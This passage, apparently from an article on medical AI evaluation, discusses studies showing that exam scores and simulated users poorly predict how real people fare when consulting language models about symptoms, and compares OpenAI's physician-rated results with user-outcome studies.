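Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter, so the users were not necessarily to blame. A model with knowledge of a disease still lacks a clinical skill if its replies don't include the question that would reveal it. Some errors also clearly came from the model itself. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's replies advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

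Even with the full scenario, the models chose the correct response only 56.3% of the time on average, so many of the participants' wrong choices may reflect poor advice. For Llama 3, the difference in accuracy between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

### What predicts success with real users

Scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using a model. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

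Simulated users were also a poor guide to how real people would perform. When a language model played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated users also varied too little, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or none did. Their success at naming conditions had no clear relationship to real users' success, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a moderate one.

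The participants were not ill, and someone who really had a terrible headache might describe it more or less carefully. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones seem more likely to prompt users for missing facts. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of the free-text replies included a question for the patient, and 60% made the advice depend on information the model didn't have, such as a blood sugar reading.

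OpenAI, which also tests its models on HealthBench, reports progress on the same skill in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). In the company's comparison, physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physician-written ones. They also found that the model's replies missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary context less often than the physicians' replies did.

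OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, four months after the ChatGPT Health test, so the Mount Sinai results may no longer reflect what users see. But OpenAI's physicians rated the model's replies, not what patients understood or did afterwards. The models in the Oxford study would also have looked much better if the study had assessed only their replies.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose an intermediate test in which the model can ask questions and the patient's answers come from a fixed script. This would show whether the model asks for the facts it needs, without relying on another model to play the patient. Finding out whether a frightened person follows the advice would still require a study with real users.
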